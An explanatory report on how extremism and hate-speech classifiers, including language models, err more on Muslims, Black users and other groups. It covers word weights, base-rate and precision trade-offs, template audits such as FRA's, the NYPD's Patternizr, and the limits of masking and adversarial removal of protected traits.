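The associations are strong even though De Smedt and colleagues included harmless Muslim voices. Their safe accounts include imams, BBC Arabic and an account devoted to the Qur'an, and they checked both groups of tweets carefully. One reason may be that 66 accounts are too few to represent how Muslims write, especially when some belong to news organisations. Tone may also matter, since automated analysis rated only 15% of the safe tweets as negative, compared with 45% of the hateful ones. An ordinary Muslim writing furiously about an air strike would therefore resemble the hateful accounts in both vocabulary and tone.

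The researchers caution that a single word doesn't necessarily indicate extremism and that combinations of words matter more. Their classifier breaks text into sequences of three characters instead of whole words, so "kuffar" becomes "kuf", "uff", "ffa" and "far". This helps it handle variant spellings, but makes it harder for an auditor to see that the classifier associates a word with extremism, because no single feature corresponds to that word.

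The 88% for "sharia" would be the chance that a tweet mentioning sharia is hateful only if half of all tweets were hateful. If one tweet in a thousand were hateful and the word were otherwise as informative as it was in this dataset, the chance would be about 0.7%.

De Smedt and colleagues trained a classifier that scored 82% on a measure that combines missed posts and false alarms. By their published counts, it wrongly flagged 8,708 of 45,000 safe tweets, or 19%. It also flagged 60 of 450 randomly chosen Wikipedia articles. The safe tweets included some by imams and some about cooking, but De Smedt and colleagues did not report whether the imams' tweets were wrongly flagged more often. An auditor would need that comparison before calling these errors religious bias.

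Some earlier detectors used religious words deliberately. Fernandez and Alani describe a classifier by Agarwal and Sureka with features for religious terms, war-related terms, offensive words and negative emotions. Agarwal and Sureka concluded that these were strong indicators that a tweet promotes hate. However, they found their training tweets through hashtags including #Islamophobia, which Muslims use to complain about prejudice, and validated the classifier on a million random tweets. A comparison like this can show that religious terms are more common in discussions of extremism than on Twitter as a whole, but not that they distinguish extremists from other religious people.

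Features other than words can also reflect religion. Ashcroft and colleagues, who trained classifiers on the style, timing and sentiment of tweets, concluded that Friday is a key day for spreading radical messages. Friday is also the day of Muslim congregational prayer, so harmless religious posts may well peak then too. If so, the timing of a post would be a proxy for the author's religion, and deleting every religious word from the text would not remove that proxy. De Smedt and colleagues doubt the 98% accuracy that Ashcroft's team reported, because the tweets covered only two months and the classifier may have memorised the hashtags of the time.

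Detectors can use terms specific to an extremist group instead of general religious vocabulary. Berger and Morgan trained one to recognise accounts that supported Islamic State from their profile descriptions, using terms such as "Islamic State" and "Caliphate State". These terms refer to an organisation and its political project, which few Muslims would mention in a profile. The classifier was 94% accurate on 1,574 hand-labelled accounts. But only about 70% of accounts had a profile description, and supporters can easily delete theirs.

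### White supremacists who don't swear

A classifier makes the opposite error, missing extremist content, when extremists avoid the words it treats as suspicious. *Very Fine People*, Hemphill's study for the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared white supremacist language with ordinary online speech. The data included 274,668 posts from the white nationalist forum Stormfront, 755,807 tweets from 2,237 "alt-right" accounts and 509,982 Reddit comments, all written between 2015 and 2021.

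Profanity was common on Reddit but rare among the white supremacists, and only a handful of Stormfront posts contained the worst slurs for Black and Jewish people. Many detectors of hate speech and toxicity, as opposed to extremism, treat profanity as a sign of abuse, so they tend to rate ordinary swearing as more abusive than it is and miss politely worded conspiracy theories about Jewish power. Twitter may have deleted the most profane posts before Hemphill's team collected the rest. Hemphill considers this unlikely, and it would not explain why Stormfront posts were just as polite.

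White supremacists still use recognisable language. A logistic regression model distinguished Stormfront posts from Reddit comments with 91% accuracy, and its highest-weighted term was "anti-white". Stormfront users also attach "white" to nouns such as "genocide" and "decline", and refer to people as "Jews" or as "Blacks", where most people would write "Black people". Hemphill recommends that platforms train models on data from extremist sites so that the models learn these patterns.

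This would probably catch more white supremacists, but it could also harm the people they attack. "Jews" appears in about one in 20 Stormfront posts and one in 10,000 Reddit comments, a ratio of 500. Its weight, calculated in the same way as for "Allah", would be ln(500), or about 6.2. A classifier that relied on that weight would be more likely to flag a synagogue's announcements. Hemphill stresses that the word is not offensive in itself and becomes a sign of white supremacy only in combination with other words. But a Reddit sample dominated by games and entertainment contains few examples from which a model could learn this, and random tweets have the same problem for "Allah".

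Common ways of preparing text can make the problem worse. Developers often reduce words to their root forms to keep the vocabulary small, which turns "Blacks" into "Black". Hemphill found the plural noun distinctive of white supremacists, but this step merges it with the adjective that Black users apply to themselves. Any weight the classifier learns for the word from white supremacists' posts then also applies to Black users' posts that contain it.

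### Associations from pretraining

Developers now often start from a language model instead of training a classifier on labelled posts alone. The model has already learned to predict words from an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it further on labelled posts, or give it a definition of extremism and ask whether a post fits. Either way, the model may bring associations from pretraining that appear nowhere in the labelled posts.

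Abid and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to continue the words "Two Muslims walked into a". About 65% of its continuations were violent, compared with about 15% for Christians, the next highest group. That 65% may be too high, because the team identified violence by keywords. In a follow-up study, *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, Hemmatian and Varshney (2022) read the violent continuations in their own data and found that 27% did not present the people named in the prompt as the perpetrators.

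After OpenAI retrained GPT-3 with human ratings to make it less toxic, Hemmatian and Varshney gave the new version 600 prompts that named Muslims, Christians or Hindus. It described these people as violent criminals only five times, all in continuations about Muslims. They then replaced the religious labels with invented names typical of each religion, such as Ayman Elamin. Across 480 prompts, the model described violent crimes 30 times, 18 with Muslim names, eight with Christian names and four with Hindu names. In all their experiments, including some with celebrities' names, bombs and terrorism appeared only in continuations about Muslims.

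Retraining seems to have weakened the link between violence and the word "Muslim" more than the link between violence and Muslim names. This is a problem for extremism classifiers because posts often contain names but seldom state anyone's religion. In one continuation, the model wrote that a man with a Muslim name shouted "Allahu Akbar" in a mosque and that this could be considered a terrorist act. A classifier with the same association might flag an ordinary expression of faith.

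But a model that writes violent stories about Muslims won't necessarily flag Muslims' posts, because judging a post is a different task. Developers have also replaced the 2022 models several times, so these rates may not hold for current ones. An auditor can repeat the name test on whichever model a platform uses.

There is some evidence of how newer models judge extremism, but not of how they treat different religions. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) asked four models whether each of 200,000 documents met any of three definitions of extremism. The documents came from Dolma, an open English-language collection used to pretrain the OLMo language models. Llama 3.3 flagged 1,262 documents, while the more recent Gemma 4 flagged 390. A fifth model, GPT-4o mini, then rechecked every document the four had flagged.

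Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, read 30 of the documents that both Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini had classified as extremist and found that only ten were. Six were hate speech without an extremist narrative, four were news articles about extremist or terrorist events, and one argued against extremism and polarisation. Even when two models agree, they can misclassify writing about extremism as extremist, as the older keyword searches did.

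The study aimed to estimate how much extremist text language models learn from. About half of the documents Mattheis read were extremist or hateful, so the researchers put the rate at roughly 100 in 200,000, or one in 2,000. Dolma contains about five billion documents other than code, so even if this rate is ten times too high, hundreds of thousands are extremist or hateful. The researchers consider one in 2,000 a lower bound because nobody rechecked the documents that the models had classified as harmless. Most of Dolma comes from widely used collections of web pages, so other developers' models have probably learned from many of the same documents.

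Nine of the ten extremist documents were right-wing, one was left-wing and none was jihadist. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms may have removed jihadist material more thoroughly, because lists of banned groups focus on it. Ten documents are too few to be sure. If a tenth of all the extremist documents were jihadist, a sample of ten would still contain none about a third of the time.

If jihadist text is scarce in pretraining data, it is probably not the main reason language models have associated Muslims with violence. Hemmatian and Varshney point to a less obvious source, text that never calls Muslims violent but mentions them more often in connection with violence. Removing extremist documents from the pretraining data would leave most of that text in place.

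## Measuring whether a classifier errs more on some groups

Word weights show what a classifier may have learned, but not how often it makes mistakes about particular people. To measure that, an auditor has to decide who belongs to which group, then compare the classifier's errors across the groups.

### Authors, subjects and communities

An auditor can group posts by their author, by the people they are about, or by the community whose language they use. The author and subject can belong to different groups, as with the Christian reporter's post about a mosque, and sometimes neither explains the error. If a classifier that is poor at Arabic wrongly flags an atheist journalist's Arabic report about an attack on a church, only a comparison by language would reveal the problem.

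The choice should also depend on the kind of error. It makes sense to compare false positives by author, because a wrongful removal mainly harms the author, and false negatives by target, because a missed threat mainly harms the people it threatens.

Many police forces record the race of the people they stop or arrest, so auditors can compare a person-based tool's errors by race, though some records are only an officer's guess. For a place-based tool, auditors can use census figures on the racial make-up of each neighbourhood.

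Moderation auditors seldom have anything comparable. Riabi and colleagues could not even establish where most of the people in their dataset lived, because about 90% of the English and Arabic posts and all of the French ones had no location. Many people on these sites use pseudonyms, and platforms restrict what researchers can see about them.

An auditor could estimate each author's religion from their name and posts. But the model making the estimates would probably rely on phrases such as "alhamdulillah", so it would find Muslims who write about their faith and overlook many who don't. If the extremism classifier reacts to the same phrases, the audit would exaggerate the false positive rate for Muslims as a whole. The platform would also have a list of its users' presumed religions, which is dangerous. Asking people to state their background and share their posts is more reliable, although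 volunteers may differ from other users. Most audits avoid the problem by grouping posts by subject or language, which an auditor can see in the text.

### Equal error rates and equal precision

Auditors commonly check whether groups have equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates or equal precision, which is the share of flagged posts that are extremist. Equalised odds, which Riabi and colleagues measured, requires both error rates to be equal across groups. A classifier that makes mistakes usually can't meet all three conditions if the groups have different base rates. The invented figures below show why.

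| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Extremist posts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Extremist posts flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 990 | 999 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 48% | 8% |

The error rates are identical, but about half of the flags in language A are correct, compared with about one in twelve in language B. To raise precision in language B to 48% without missing more extremist posts, the developer would have to cut its false flags from 999 to 99. Harmless posts in language A would then be ten times as likely to be flagged as harmless posts in language B.

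The general rule follows from the definition of precision:

precision ÷ (1 − precision) = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − false negative rate) ÷ false positive rate]

The left side is the odds that a flagged post is extremist. If two groups have the same error rates, the last bracket is the same for both, so a difference in base rates must produce a difference in precision, except in extreme cases such as a classifier that never flags a harmless post. This conflict between equal error rates and equal precision is well known from tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, which Alexandra Chouldechova examined in a 2017 study.

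The false positive rate matters most to someone like the Instagram user with the bridal photo, because it is the chance that the classifier will flag a harmless post like theirs. Precision matters more to a platform deciding how far to trust a flag without human review. A platform might also defend a high false positive rate for one group by pointing out that precision is equal across groups. That defence depends on the group's base rate, which is estimated from people's labels. If annotators are too quick to label posts in language A extremist, that language's base rate looks higher than it is, and some false positives count as correct flags.

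### Swapping identity terms

Template tests don't require knowing who wrote a post. The tester writes a sentence with a blank, such as "I am […]", and fills the blank with "Muslim", "Christian" and other identity terms. Only the term changes, so any difference in the classifier's score comes from it. The tester can also write the same mix of harmless and offensive sentences for each group, which removes differences in base rate.

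The main weakness of template tests is that their sentences are artificial. People seldom post "I am Muslim" and nothing else, and a classifier may behave differently when a longer post gives more context. The tests also cover only the terms their designers thought of. Swapping one group for another can change the meaning of a sentence in other ways too, since a sentence about banning headscarves means something different when it concerns Buddhists. A template test can therefore show that a classifier reacts to a word, but not how many real posts it wrongly flags as a result.

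### The Fundamental Rights Agency's experiment

FRA's *Bias in Algorithms* (2022) contains an unusually detailed template test. It concerns offensive speech, not extremism, and because most companies keep their models private, the agency built its own. It trained three types of model in each of three languages, English, German and Italian, making nine in all:

- Model 1 used logistic regression on the words in a post and ignored their order, so it learned only from the labelled posts.
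- Model 2 was a neural network with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how words relate to one another in other text.
- Model 3 adapted a pretrained language model, which also takes account of the surrounding words.

The English training data consisted of more than 90,000 tweets labelled by crowdworkers. For German, FRA combined two Twitter datasets of about 15,000 and 27,000 posts that researchers had labelled. The Italian data came from Amnesty International Italy, whose volunteers had labelled about 108,000 posts from Facebook and Twitter.

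FRA then filled nine templates with identity terms, verbs such as "love" and "hate", and adjectives such as "great" and "disgusting". This produced over 7,300 English sentences. The research team judged about half of them offensive. The German and Italian sets were twice as large because they included masculine and feminine forms. Altogether, the models made more than 110,000 predictions.

On average, the English models wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless sentences with terms for Muslims, 51% of those with terms for gay people and 38% of those with terms for Jews. The rates were very low for most other groups, although Model 1 also had high rates for terms such as "refugee" and "Nigerian". The bias had the opposite effect on offensive sentences, where the models missed about 11% to 20% of those that mentioned Muslims, gay people or Jews, but around half of those that mentioned most other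 groups. An auditor who measured only missed abuse might therefore conclude that the models protected Muslims particularly well.

The German models had a higher average false positive rate than the English ones, and the worst results were for "refugee". Model 3 flagged almost every sentence containing the term. Model 2 flagged about one in five harmless sentences containing it and missed half of the offensive ones. For "Muslim", "foreigner" and "Roma", the German models on average flagged at least a third of harmless sentences. In Italian, the average false positive rate was between 66% and 85% for terms linked to Muslims, Africans, Jews, foreigners, Roma and Nigerians.

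The simplest template was a statement of identity. For each language, the table gives the three models' average predicted probability that the sentence is offensive. Where two figures appear, the first is for the feminine form and the second for the masculine.

| "I am …" | English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist | 11% | 18% / 18% | 30% / 30% |
| Christian | 5% | 18% / 21% | 43% / 34% |
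| Jewish | 33% | 19% / 18% | 47% / 67% |
| Muslim | 72% | 21% / 23% | 90% / 78% |

The averages hide large differences between models. For "I am Jewish", Model 3 gave a probability of 86%, while the simpler models gave 9% and 5%. The German models treated all four religions similarly in this sentence but wrongly flagged many other harmless sentences about Muslims. Testing one template is therefore not enough to show that a model is unbiased.

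FRA traced part of the bias to the labelled posts, in which the word "Muslim" appeared disproportionately often in offensive examples. It suspected that whoever collected the data had searched specifically for hatred of Muslims. In English, the pretrained parts of Models 2 and 3 reduced some of this bias, but the word embeddings in Model 2 increased the false positive rate for "Jew". In German and Italian, Model 1 wrongly flagged feminine and masculine terms about equally often, while Model 2 erred more on masculine terms and Model 3 erred more on feminine ones. A developer who switches to a more advanced model therefore can't assume that it will be less biased or biased in the same way.

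Single words often affected the scores more than the meaning of the sentence did. The English models gave higher offensiveness scores to a sentence objecting to people who want to kill a group than to one endorsing the killing, probably because the objection included the word "hate". Italian Model 3 rated both sentences as almost certainly offensive when they named Africans and almost certainly not offensive when they named Europeans. A writer could also exploit the effect of single words. Adding "Love" to "Kill all Europeans" lowered its probability of being offensive from 73% to 45% in English Model 3.

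FRA also tested for dialect bias, using real tweets instead of templates. A separate tool estimated how likely each English tweet was to be in African American English. Among tweets labelled harmless, the three models wrongly flagged 3.3% to 3.8% of those least likely to be in the dialect and 5.1% to 6.2% of those most likely. This agrees with Sap and colleagues' 2019 findings. But the tool is unreliable on short texts, and FRA had no information about the writers' ethnicity, so it could not establish that the models were biased against African American writers.

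In the dialect test, the same English models that wrongly flagged 60% of harmless template sentences about Muslims flagged only a few per cent of harmless tweets. The tweets came from the dataset used to build the models, which probably made them easier to classify, and few may have mentioned Muslims. Even so, the 60% figure does not show what share of Muslims' ordinary posts such a model would remove.

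The results are also difficult to apply to extremism because different words can cause the errors. In hate-speech data, "Muslim" is common in the offensive examples because people abuse Muslims, whereas the religious words in jihadist data come from the extremists themselves. A model trained on either can flag a harmless Muslim's post. A template test for an extremism classifier would therefore need phrases such as "alhamdulillah" and "the umma", and everyday sentences about prayer, as well as the word "Muslim".

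### Commercial services and language models

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services that, unlike FRA's models, were in use on platforms. The services came from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The researchers sent them over five million queries between March and August 2024, using text from four datasets of hate speech and toxic comments. The services tended to flag too much content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, and to miss hatred expressed without slurs or the name of a group.

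One dataset, written largely by a language model, contained 200 toxic and 200 harmless statements about Jews. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so at least 185 of the statements it flagged were harmless. Jigsaw's Perspective instead flagged too little. Across all groups in the dataset, it missed 75.4% of the toxic statements and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones.

Perspective ranked these statements better than one would guess from that last figure. Given a random toxic statement and a random harmless one, it scored the toxic one higher 83% of the time. A lower threshold would therefore have caught many more toxic statements, but it would also have flagged more harmless ones. Customers of these services usually set the threshold themselves, so they can learn little about their own error rates from an audit that uses a different threshold.

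Hartmann and colleagues also replaced identity terms with those of dominant groups, in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts. Differences between groups varied more in the real posts, where the term's effect depended on the context. Amazon's service showed the strongest bias overall against terms for Muslims and Jews, though not in sentences that were already hateful. OpenAI's service appeared the least biased.

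Google's service had performed badly on content about Muslims, but swapping the word "Muslim" made little difference. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the service may have reacted to words that appear alongside "Muslim", such as "Islam". If so, a test that swapped only the names of groups would have missed the bias. This problem matters even more for extremism classifiers, since a post like the bridal one can reveal a religion without naming it.

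The benchmark labels were also imperfect. Two of the researchers examined a sample of 928 apparent false positives and judged that, depending on the service, 2% to 13% really were hateful. Among the apparent false negatives, they judged 7% to 12% harmless. A small gap between groups could therefore come from labeling errors.

Newer language models seem to overreact less to the names of groups. Wang and Song (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026) tested four models from Chinese developers in September 2026, again on hate speech. They filled each of 421 English templates from HateCheck, a public test set, with the same seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Across the full test set, every model scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences.

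A classifier can appear biased because the test set contains different kinds of statements for different groups. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. But the test set includes reclaimed slurs, which people use about their own group, for only some of the groups, and these accounted for eight of the model's 13 errors. On sentences that were identical except for the group, the gap between Black people and the average of the other groups shrank to 3.6 percentage points, and most other gaps in false positives largely disappeared.

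The errors on reclaimed slurs still matter, because they remove the speech of the people who use them. An auditor should report both the raw and the controlled rate. The raw rate shows how the model treats the kinds of things people say about or within each group, provided the test set represents them fairly, while the controlled rate isolates the model's reaction to the group's name. Only 96 of the identical templates were harmless, so one error changes a group's false positive rate by about a percentage point, and the test could easily miss a smaller bias.

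False negatives showed a clearer bias, against women. The model Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The models' explanations often described hatred of women as dislike of an individual, but described the same words about trans people as an attack on a group. These explanations may not reflect how the models reached their answers, but they give an auditor something specific to investigate.

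Wang and Song then gave the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech. The gap for women did not close, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. The definition does not list immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Platforms that give a language model a written definition of extremism, or a list of banned groups, should therefore test the model on cases the text leaves out.

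### Evidence on extremism itself

Tests of this kind on extremism are much rarer. The audits in the fairness discussion of the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) concern toxicity. Riabi and colleagues still provide the clearest comparison by religion or ethnicity on extremist content, using synthetic posts with invented authors. Of the three models they compared, the one with the best overall performance also had the largest differences between groups in English. It was trained on tweets, which the researchers think may have made it both better at recognising social media language and more biased. Overall performance is therefore a poor guide to fairness, although the problems with the synthetic posts apply here too.

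Other studies compare ideologies. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research*, found that GPT-3.5 was better at classifying far-left extremist posts and GPT-4 at far-right ones. Both models are now old, but the difference between them is a reason to repeat an audit whenever a platform changes its model.

In *IYKYK* (2025), de Kock, Talat and colleagues tested how well seven language models recognised the coded vocabulary of two forums, the white nationalist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels. The best model scored 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront on F1, which combines the share of accepted words that are really coded terms with the share of coded terms found. Coded terms were more common among the Incels words, and this could produce a gap of that size even if the model's error rates were the same on both forums. Experts had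 classed 1,401 of the 3,050 candidate words from Incels as coded terms, but only 399 of the 3,050 from Stormfront. A model that missed 20% of the coded terms and wrongly accepted 10% of the other words on both forums would score about 83% for Incels and 65% for Stormfront.

The models were also worse at defining Stormfront's terms, which suggests at least some of the difference is real. Incels users build many words from the same few parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx", so a model that knows the parts can often work out a new word. Neither this study nor the one by Dong and colleagues tested whether the models treated harmless posts differently by race or religion.

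An auditor of a deployed extremism detector may have only an overall figure from the developer. In February 2018 the UK Home Office announced a tool that analysed sound and images to find Islamic State propaganda videos. It had developed the tool with ASI Data Science and trained it on more than 1,000 of the group's videos. According to the Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*, the tool detected 94% of the propaganda with "99.995% accuracy", and only 50 of a million randomly selected videos would need human review.

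Almost all randomly selected videos are harmless, so nearly all of those 50 would be false flags, a false positive rate of about 50 in a million, or 0.005%. But the Home Office did not break the figure down by religion or language. The errors may not be spread evenly, because Islamic State's videos often include religious chants and recitation, as do many harmless videos by Muslims.

Suppose that 20,000 of the million videos are harmless devotional ones and that all 50 false flags fall on them. The false positive rate for devotional videos is then 50 ÷ 20,000, or 0.25%, which is fifty times the average, while the rate for all other harmless videos is zero. Even if only half of the false flags fell on devotional videos, their rate would be 0.125%, about 49 times the rate for other harmless videos.

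A random sample of 1,000 videos would probably not reveal the problem. It would contain about 20 devotional videos, and even if the tool flags 0.25% of such videos, there is a 95% chance that it would flag none of the 20.

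## Removing protected variables and their proxies

Blinding a model, which means removing protected variables and their proxies from its data, is the most obvious remedy when it errs more often on one group, because a model can't use information it never receives. Police developers have tried this on tabular data, where it should be easiest. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has described one attempt in unusual detail.

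### Patternizr

The NYPD's Patternizr tool helps investigators find burglaries, robberies and grand larcenies (thefts of valuable property) that the same person may have committed. It links past crimes instead of forecasting new ones, so it only loosely fits the usual idea of predictive policing, but its designers and critics both discuss it under that name.

An analyst picks one crime report, and Patternizr compares it with hundreds of thousands of others. It gives each pair a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the two crimes are to belong together, and the analyst reads the highest-scoring reports first. *A Recommendation Engine to Aid in Identifying Crime Patterns*, by the software's designers, Chohlas-Wood and Levine, describes a thief who stole power drills and attacked an employee with a hypodermic needle. Patternizr found a robbery in a distant precinct that also involved a drill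 and a needle, and the police later arrested the perpetrator.

The models learned from about 10,000 past patterns for each type of crime. They receive only some of the information in a crime report:

| In the crime report | What the models receive |
|---|---|
| Suspect's race and gender | Nothing |
| Police precinct | Nothing |
| Location | The distance between the two crimes, how common crime is at each place, and which very large square of the city their midpoint falls in |
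| Suspects' height, weight, number and use of force | How similar the two reports are |
| Written narrative, suspect's words, property taken | How similar the wording is |

The designers left out the precinct so they could find patterns that cross precinct boundaries, but they made the squares large for fairness. Each square is more than nine miles wide, and about 11 cover the city, so a square contains many neighbourhoods and reveals little about the race of the people in any one neighbourhood.

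But the models also receive a figure for how common crime is at each exact location. Two neighbourhoods in the same square can have very different figures, and recorded crime partly reflects where police patrol. This feature may therefore restore some of the information that the large squares removed.

To test for racial disparity, Chohlas-Wood and Levine drew 5 to 10 million random pairs of crimes of each type. They counted how many of the pairs that Patternizr scored above 0.5 involved a suspect of each race. No race appeared more often among these pairs than among random pairs, after allowing for sampling error. The designers concluded they had found no evidence of bias and called the tool fair.

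The test rules out the possibility that Patternizr adds to the racial imbalance already in the database, but it can't detect the imbalance itself. If over-policing causes Black suspects to appear in 60% of random pairs, a tool that recommends them in 60% of its pairs will pass. The test also counts correct and incorrect recommendations together, so it doesn't compare error rates between groups. And it doesn't include a version of Patternizr that received race as an input, so it can't show whether withholding race made any difference.

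### What the critics replied

Griffard (2019), in *A Bias-Free Predictive Policing Tool?*, points out that officers' written narratives can reintroduce race through phrases such as "dark complexion". Griffard also notes that the designers published no figures on the racial make-up of their training data, which probably over-represents Black and Latino men.

She argues that blinding the model could make analysts rely more on race. The analyst who reviews a recommendation can still read the suspect's race and sex in the report. The software has already taken height and weight into account, so those usually match, and race and sex are among the few details left to check. If they match too, the analyst may treat the match as strong confirmation. But if 40% of the suspects in the database share that race and sex, about 40% of wrong recommendations would match by chance.

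Griffard accepts that comparing suspects' descriptions is a normal part of police work. Her argument is about how much weight a match gets, and nobody has measured this for Patternizr. Patternizr's designers considered human review their most important protection against wrongful enforcement.

The NYPD defended Patternizr by pointing to the hidden attributes and the fairness test, according to TechTarget's *NYPD's Patternizr crime analysis tool raises AI bias concerns*. The New York Civil Liberties Union replied that the police had not allowed it to review the tool before the rollout. Levine told Governing that other police departments could build their own versions because the NYPD had published the algorithm. However, outsiders would also need the crime reports to repeat the fairness test.

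A tool can produce racial disparities even when race is not an input. COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, does not use race, but Griffard cites ProPublica's finding that Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to be labeled higher risk and then not reoffend. COMPAS's developers said it was difficult to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that leaving these out made the predictions less accurate.

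Some companies have tried to avoid police records instead. ShotSpotter, which bought the place-based tool HunchLab, says its software reduces bias by using "objective, non-crime data". Sharma and Nijjar (2023), in *Post-racial politics, pre-emption and in/security*, object that neighbourhood boundaries, local amenities and economic indicators can together act as proxies for race. They similarly argue that counter-terrorism profiling can single out Muslims without any category for religion. Their argument is theoretical, so it gives auditors a reason to test for proxies but no estimate of how much effect the proxies have.

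In the United Kingdom, Amnesty International's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that at least 33 police forces had used predictive tools, 32 for places and 11 for individuals. Amnesty argued that the tools reproduce discrimination because they rely on data from practices such as stop and search, which police use disproportionately on Black people. Removing ethnicity as a variable would leave those data in the tool. But a survey of tools and their data can't show how much of any disparity comes from proxies.

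### Masking words in a post

For text, the closest equivalent of deleting a column is masking, which replaces identity terms such as "Muslim" or "Jewish" with a neutral marker. Masking would not change the invented post "Eid Mubarak from Bradford! See you all at Zaynab's after prayers," because it contains no identity term. Most readers would still guess the author's religion from the festival greeting, the place, the name and the mention of prayers.

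A few words in a post can together be strong evidence of the author's religion. Suppose that 5% of authors are Muslim, so the odds that a random author is Muslim are 1 to 19. Suppose also that a post contains three words that are each eight times as likely to appear in a Muslim author's post as in anyone else's, and that the words occur independently within each group. Each word multiplies the odds by eight, so the three together raise them to about 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

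| Words in the post | Odds that the author is Muslim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One | 8 to 19 | 30% |
| Two | 64 to 19 | 77% |
| Three | 512 to 19 | 96% |

This calculation does not use the word "Muslim". Real words are rarely independent, and if the second and third always appeared with the first, they would add no information and the probability would stay at 30%. In most posts the words are partly dependent, but a long post or a user's whole history contains far more than three clues.

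Masking "Muslim" can leave a classifier biased, even if it doesn't infer anyone's religion, because related words such as "Eid" can still have positive weights. In a logistic regression, masking can even increase those weights. If "Muslim" and "Eid" often appear in the same extremist examples, the model splits the weight between them, and training it without "Muslim" may increase the weight on "Eid".

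Some proxies for religion have no religious content. Fernandez and Alani describe indicators that Lara-Cabrera and colleagues took from social science theories of radicalisation and turned mostly into keyword lists. The indicators include frustration, a perception of discrimination and negative ideas about Western society. People who face discrimination are more likely to write about it, so a detector that used these indicators could flag Muslims who complain about prejudice, even after a developer masked every reference to Islam.

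Dialect is harder still to mask because it affects spelling and grammar throughout a post. A student thesis by Han, *Mitigating Racial Bias in Social Media Hate Speech Detection*, gives the error rates behind the 2019 hate speech study by Sap and colleagues. On one dataset, the classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. On another, it wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively. Han proposed replacing the dialect's words and grammar with standard equivalents before training. This might work for common expressions, but mistakes in the rewriting would introduce new errors. A similar tool for extremism would have to standardise Palestinian Arabic without changing the author's meaning.

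### Fridays

The time of a post can also be a proxy for religion. Ashcroft and colleagues found in 2015 that jihadist tweets cluster on Fridays, the day of congregational prayer, which may be an example. The finding calls for caution because the tweets they studied all contained hashtags related to Islamic State, and *Understanding the Radical Mind* criticises their method as highly dependent on its data.

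Suppose Muslim users write 20% of their posts on Fridays and other users write one seventh, or about 14%. A single Friday post then raises the probability that its author is Muslim from 5% to about 7%. If 100 of an account's 500 posts are from Fridays, the probability rises to about 96%, provided the posts are independent. Timing can therefore be a strong proxy when a classifier scores whole accounts, even though it is a weak one for single posts.

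The time of a post, unlike its dialect, is easy to hide from a classifier because platforms store it in its own field. A developer can delete the time or record only the week, much as Patternizr's designers replaced exact positions with large squares. The same applies to an account's stated location, language setting and profile photo. But in images and video, the clues to race or religion are part of the content. A developer would have to blur headscarves and flags or remove recitation from the soundtrack, which would also remove the logos and chants that identify an armed group's propaganda.

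### Removing traits inside the model

Developers can also leave the text unchanged and try to remove information about the trait from the model's internal representation. A neural network turns a post into a vector, a list of numbers, and then makes its decision from that vector. If the vector contains no information about religion, the decision can't depend on religion, whatever words the post contains.

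Adversarial training is meant to achieve this. While the network learns its main task, a second network, called the adversary, learns to predict the trait from the vector. The first network is also trained to make the adversary's predictions less accurate. When those predictions are no better than chance, the trait appears to have been removed.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether a writer's race, gender or age had really been removed from a network's vectors. They trained networks on about 160,000 tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it had mentioned another user. Neither task concerned extremism or had any inherent connection with those traits. They then froze each network and trained a new classifier, the "attacker", to recover the trait from the network's vectors. They balanced the data so that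 guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Main task | Trait | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In every case, the adversary's accuracy had fallen to about 50%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have concluded that the trait had been removed. But an attacker with the same design, trained on the same tweets, still recovered some information about the trait. It did even better on new tweets, recovering race from the sentiment model 59.7% of the time.

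The researchers tried larger adversaries, stronger penalties and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy on race to 54.8%, but the model's accuracy on sentiment also fell, from 67.4% to 63.8%. No method worked best for every trait, and none removed all the information. Some may remain because words that strongly identify a group appear too rarely in training for the adversary to learn from them. Unusual transliterations of Arabic phrases could cause the same problem in an extremism classifier.

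A protected trait is harder to remove when it is correlated with the label. Elazar and Goldberg built a training set in which one racial group wrote most of the positive tweets and the other wrote most of the negative ones. The attacker correctly predicted race 73.5% of the time after ordinary training and 58.6% of the time after the most successful adversarial training. This imbalance is extreme in datasets of jihadist posts and random tweets.

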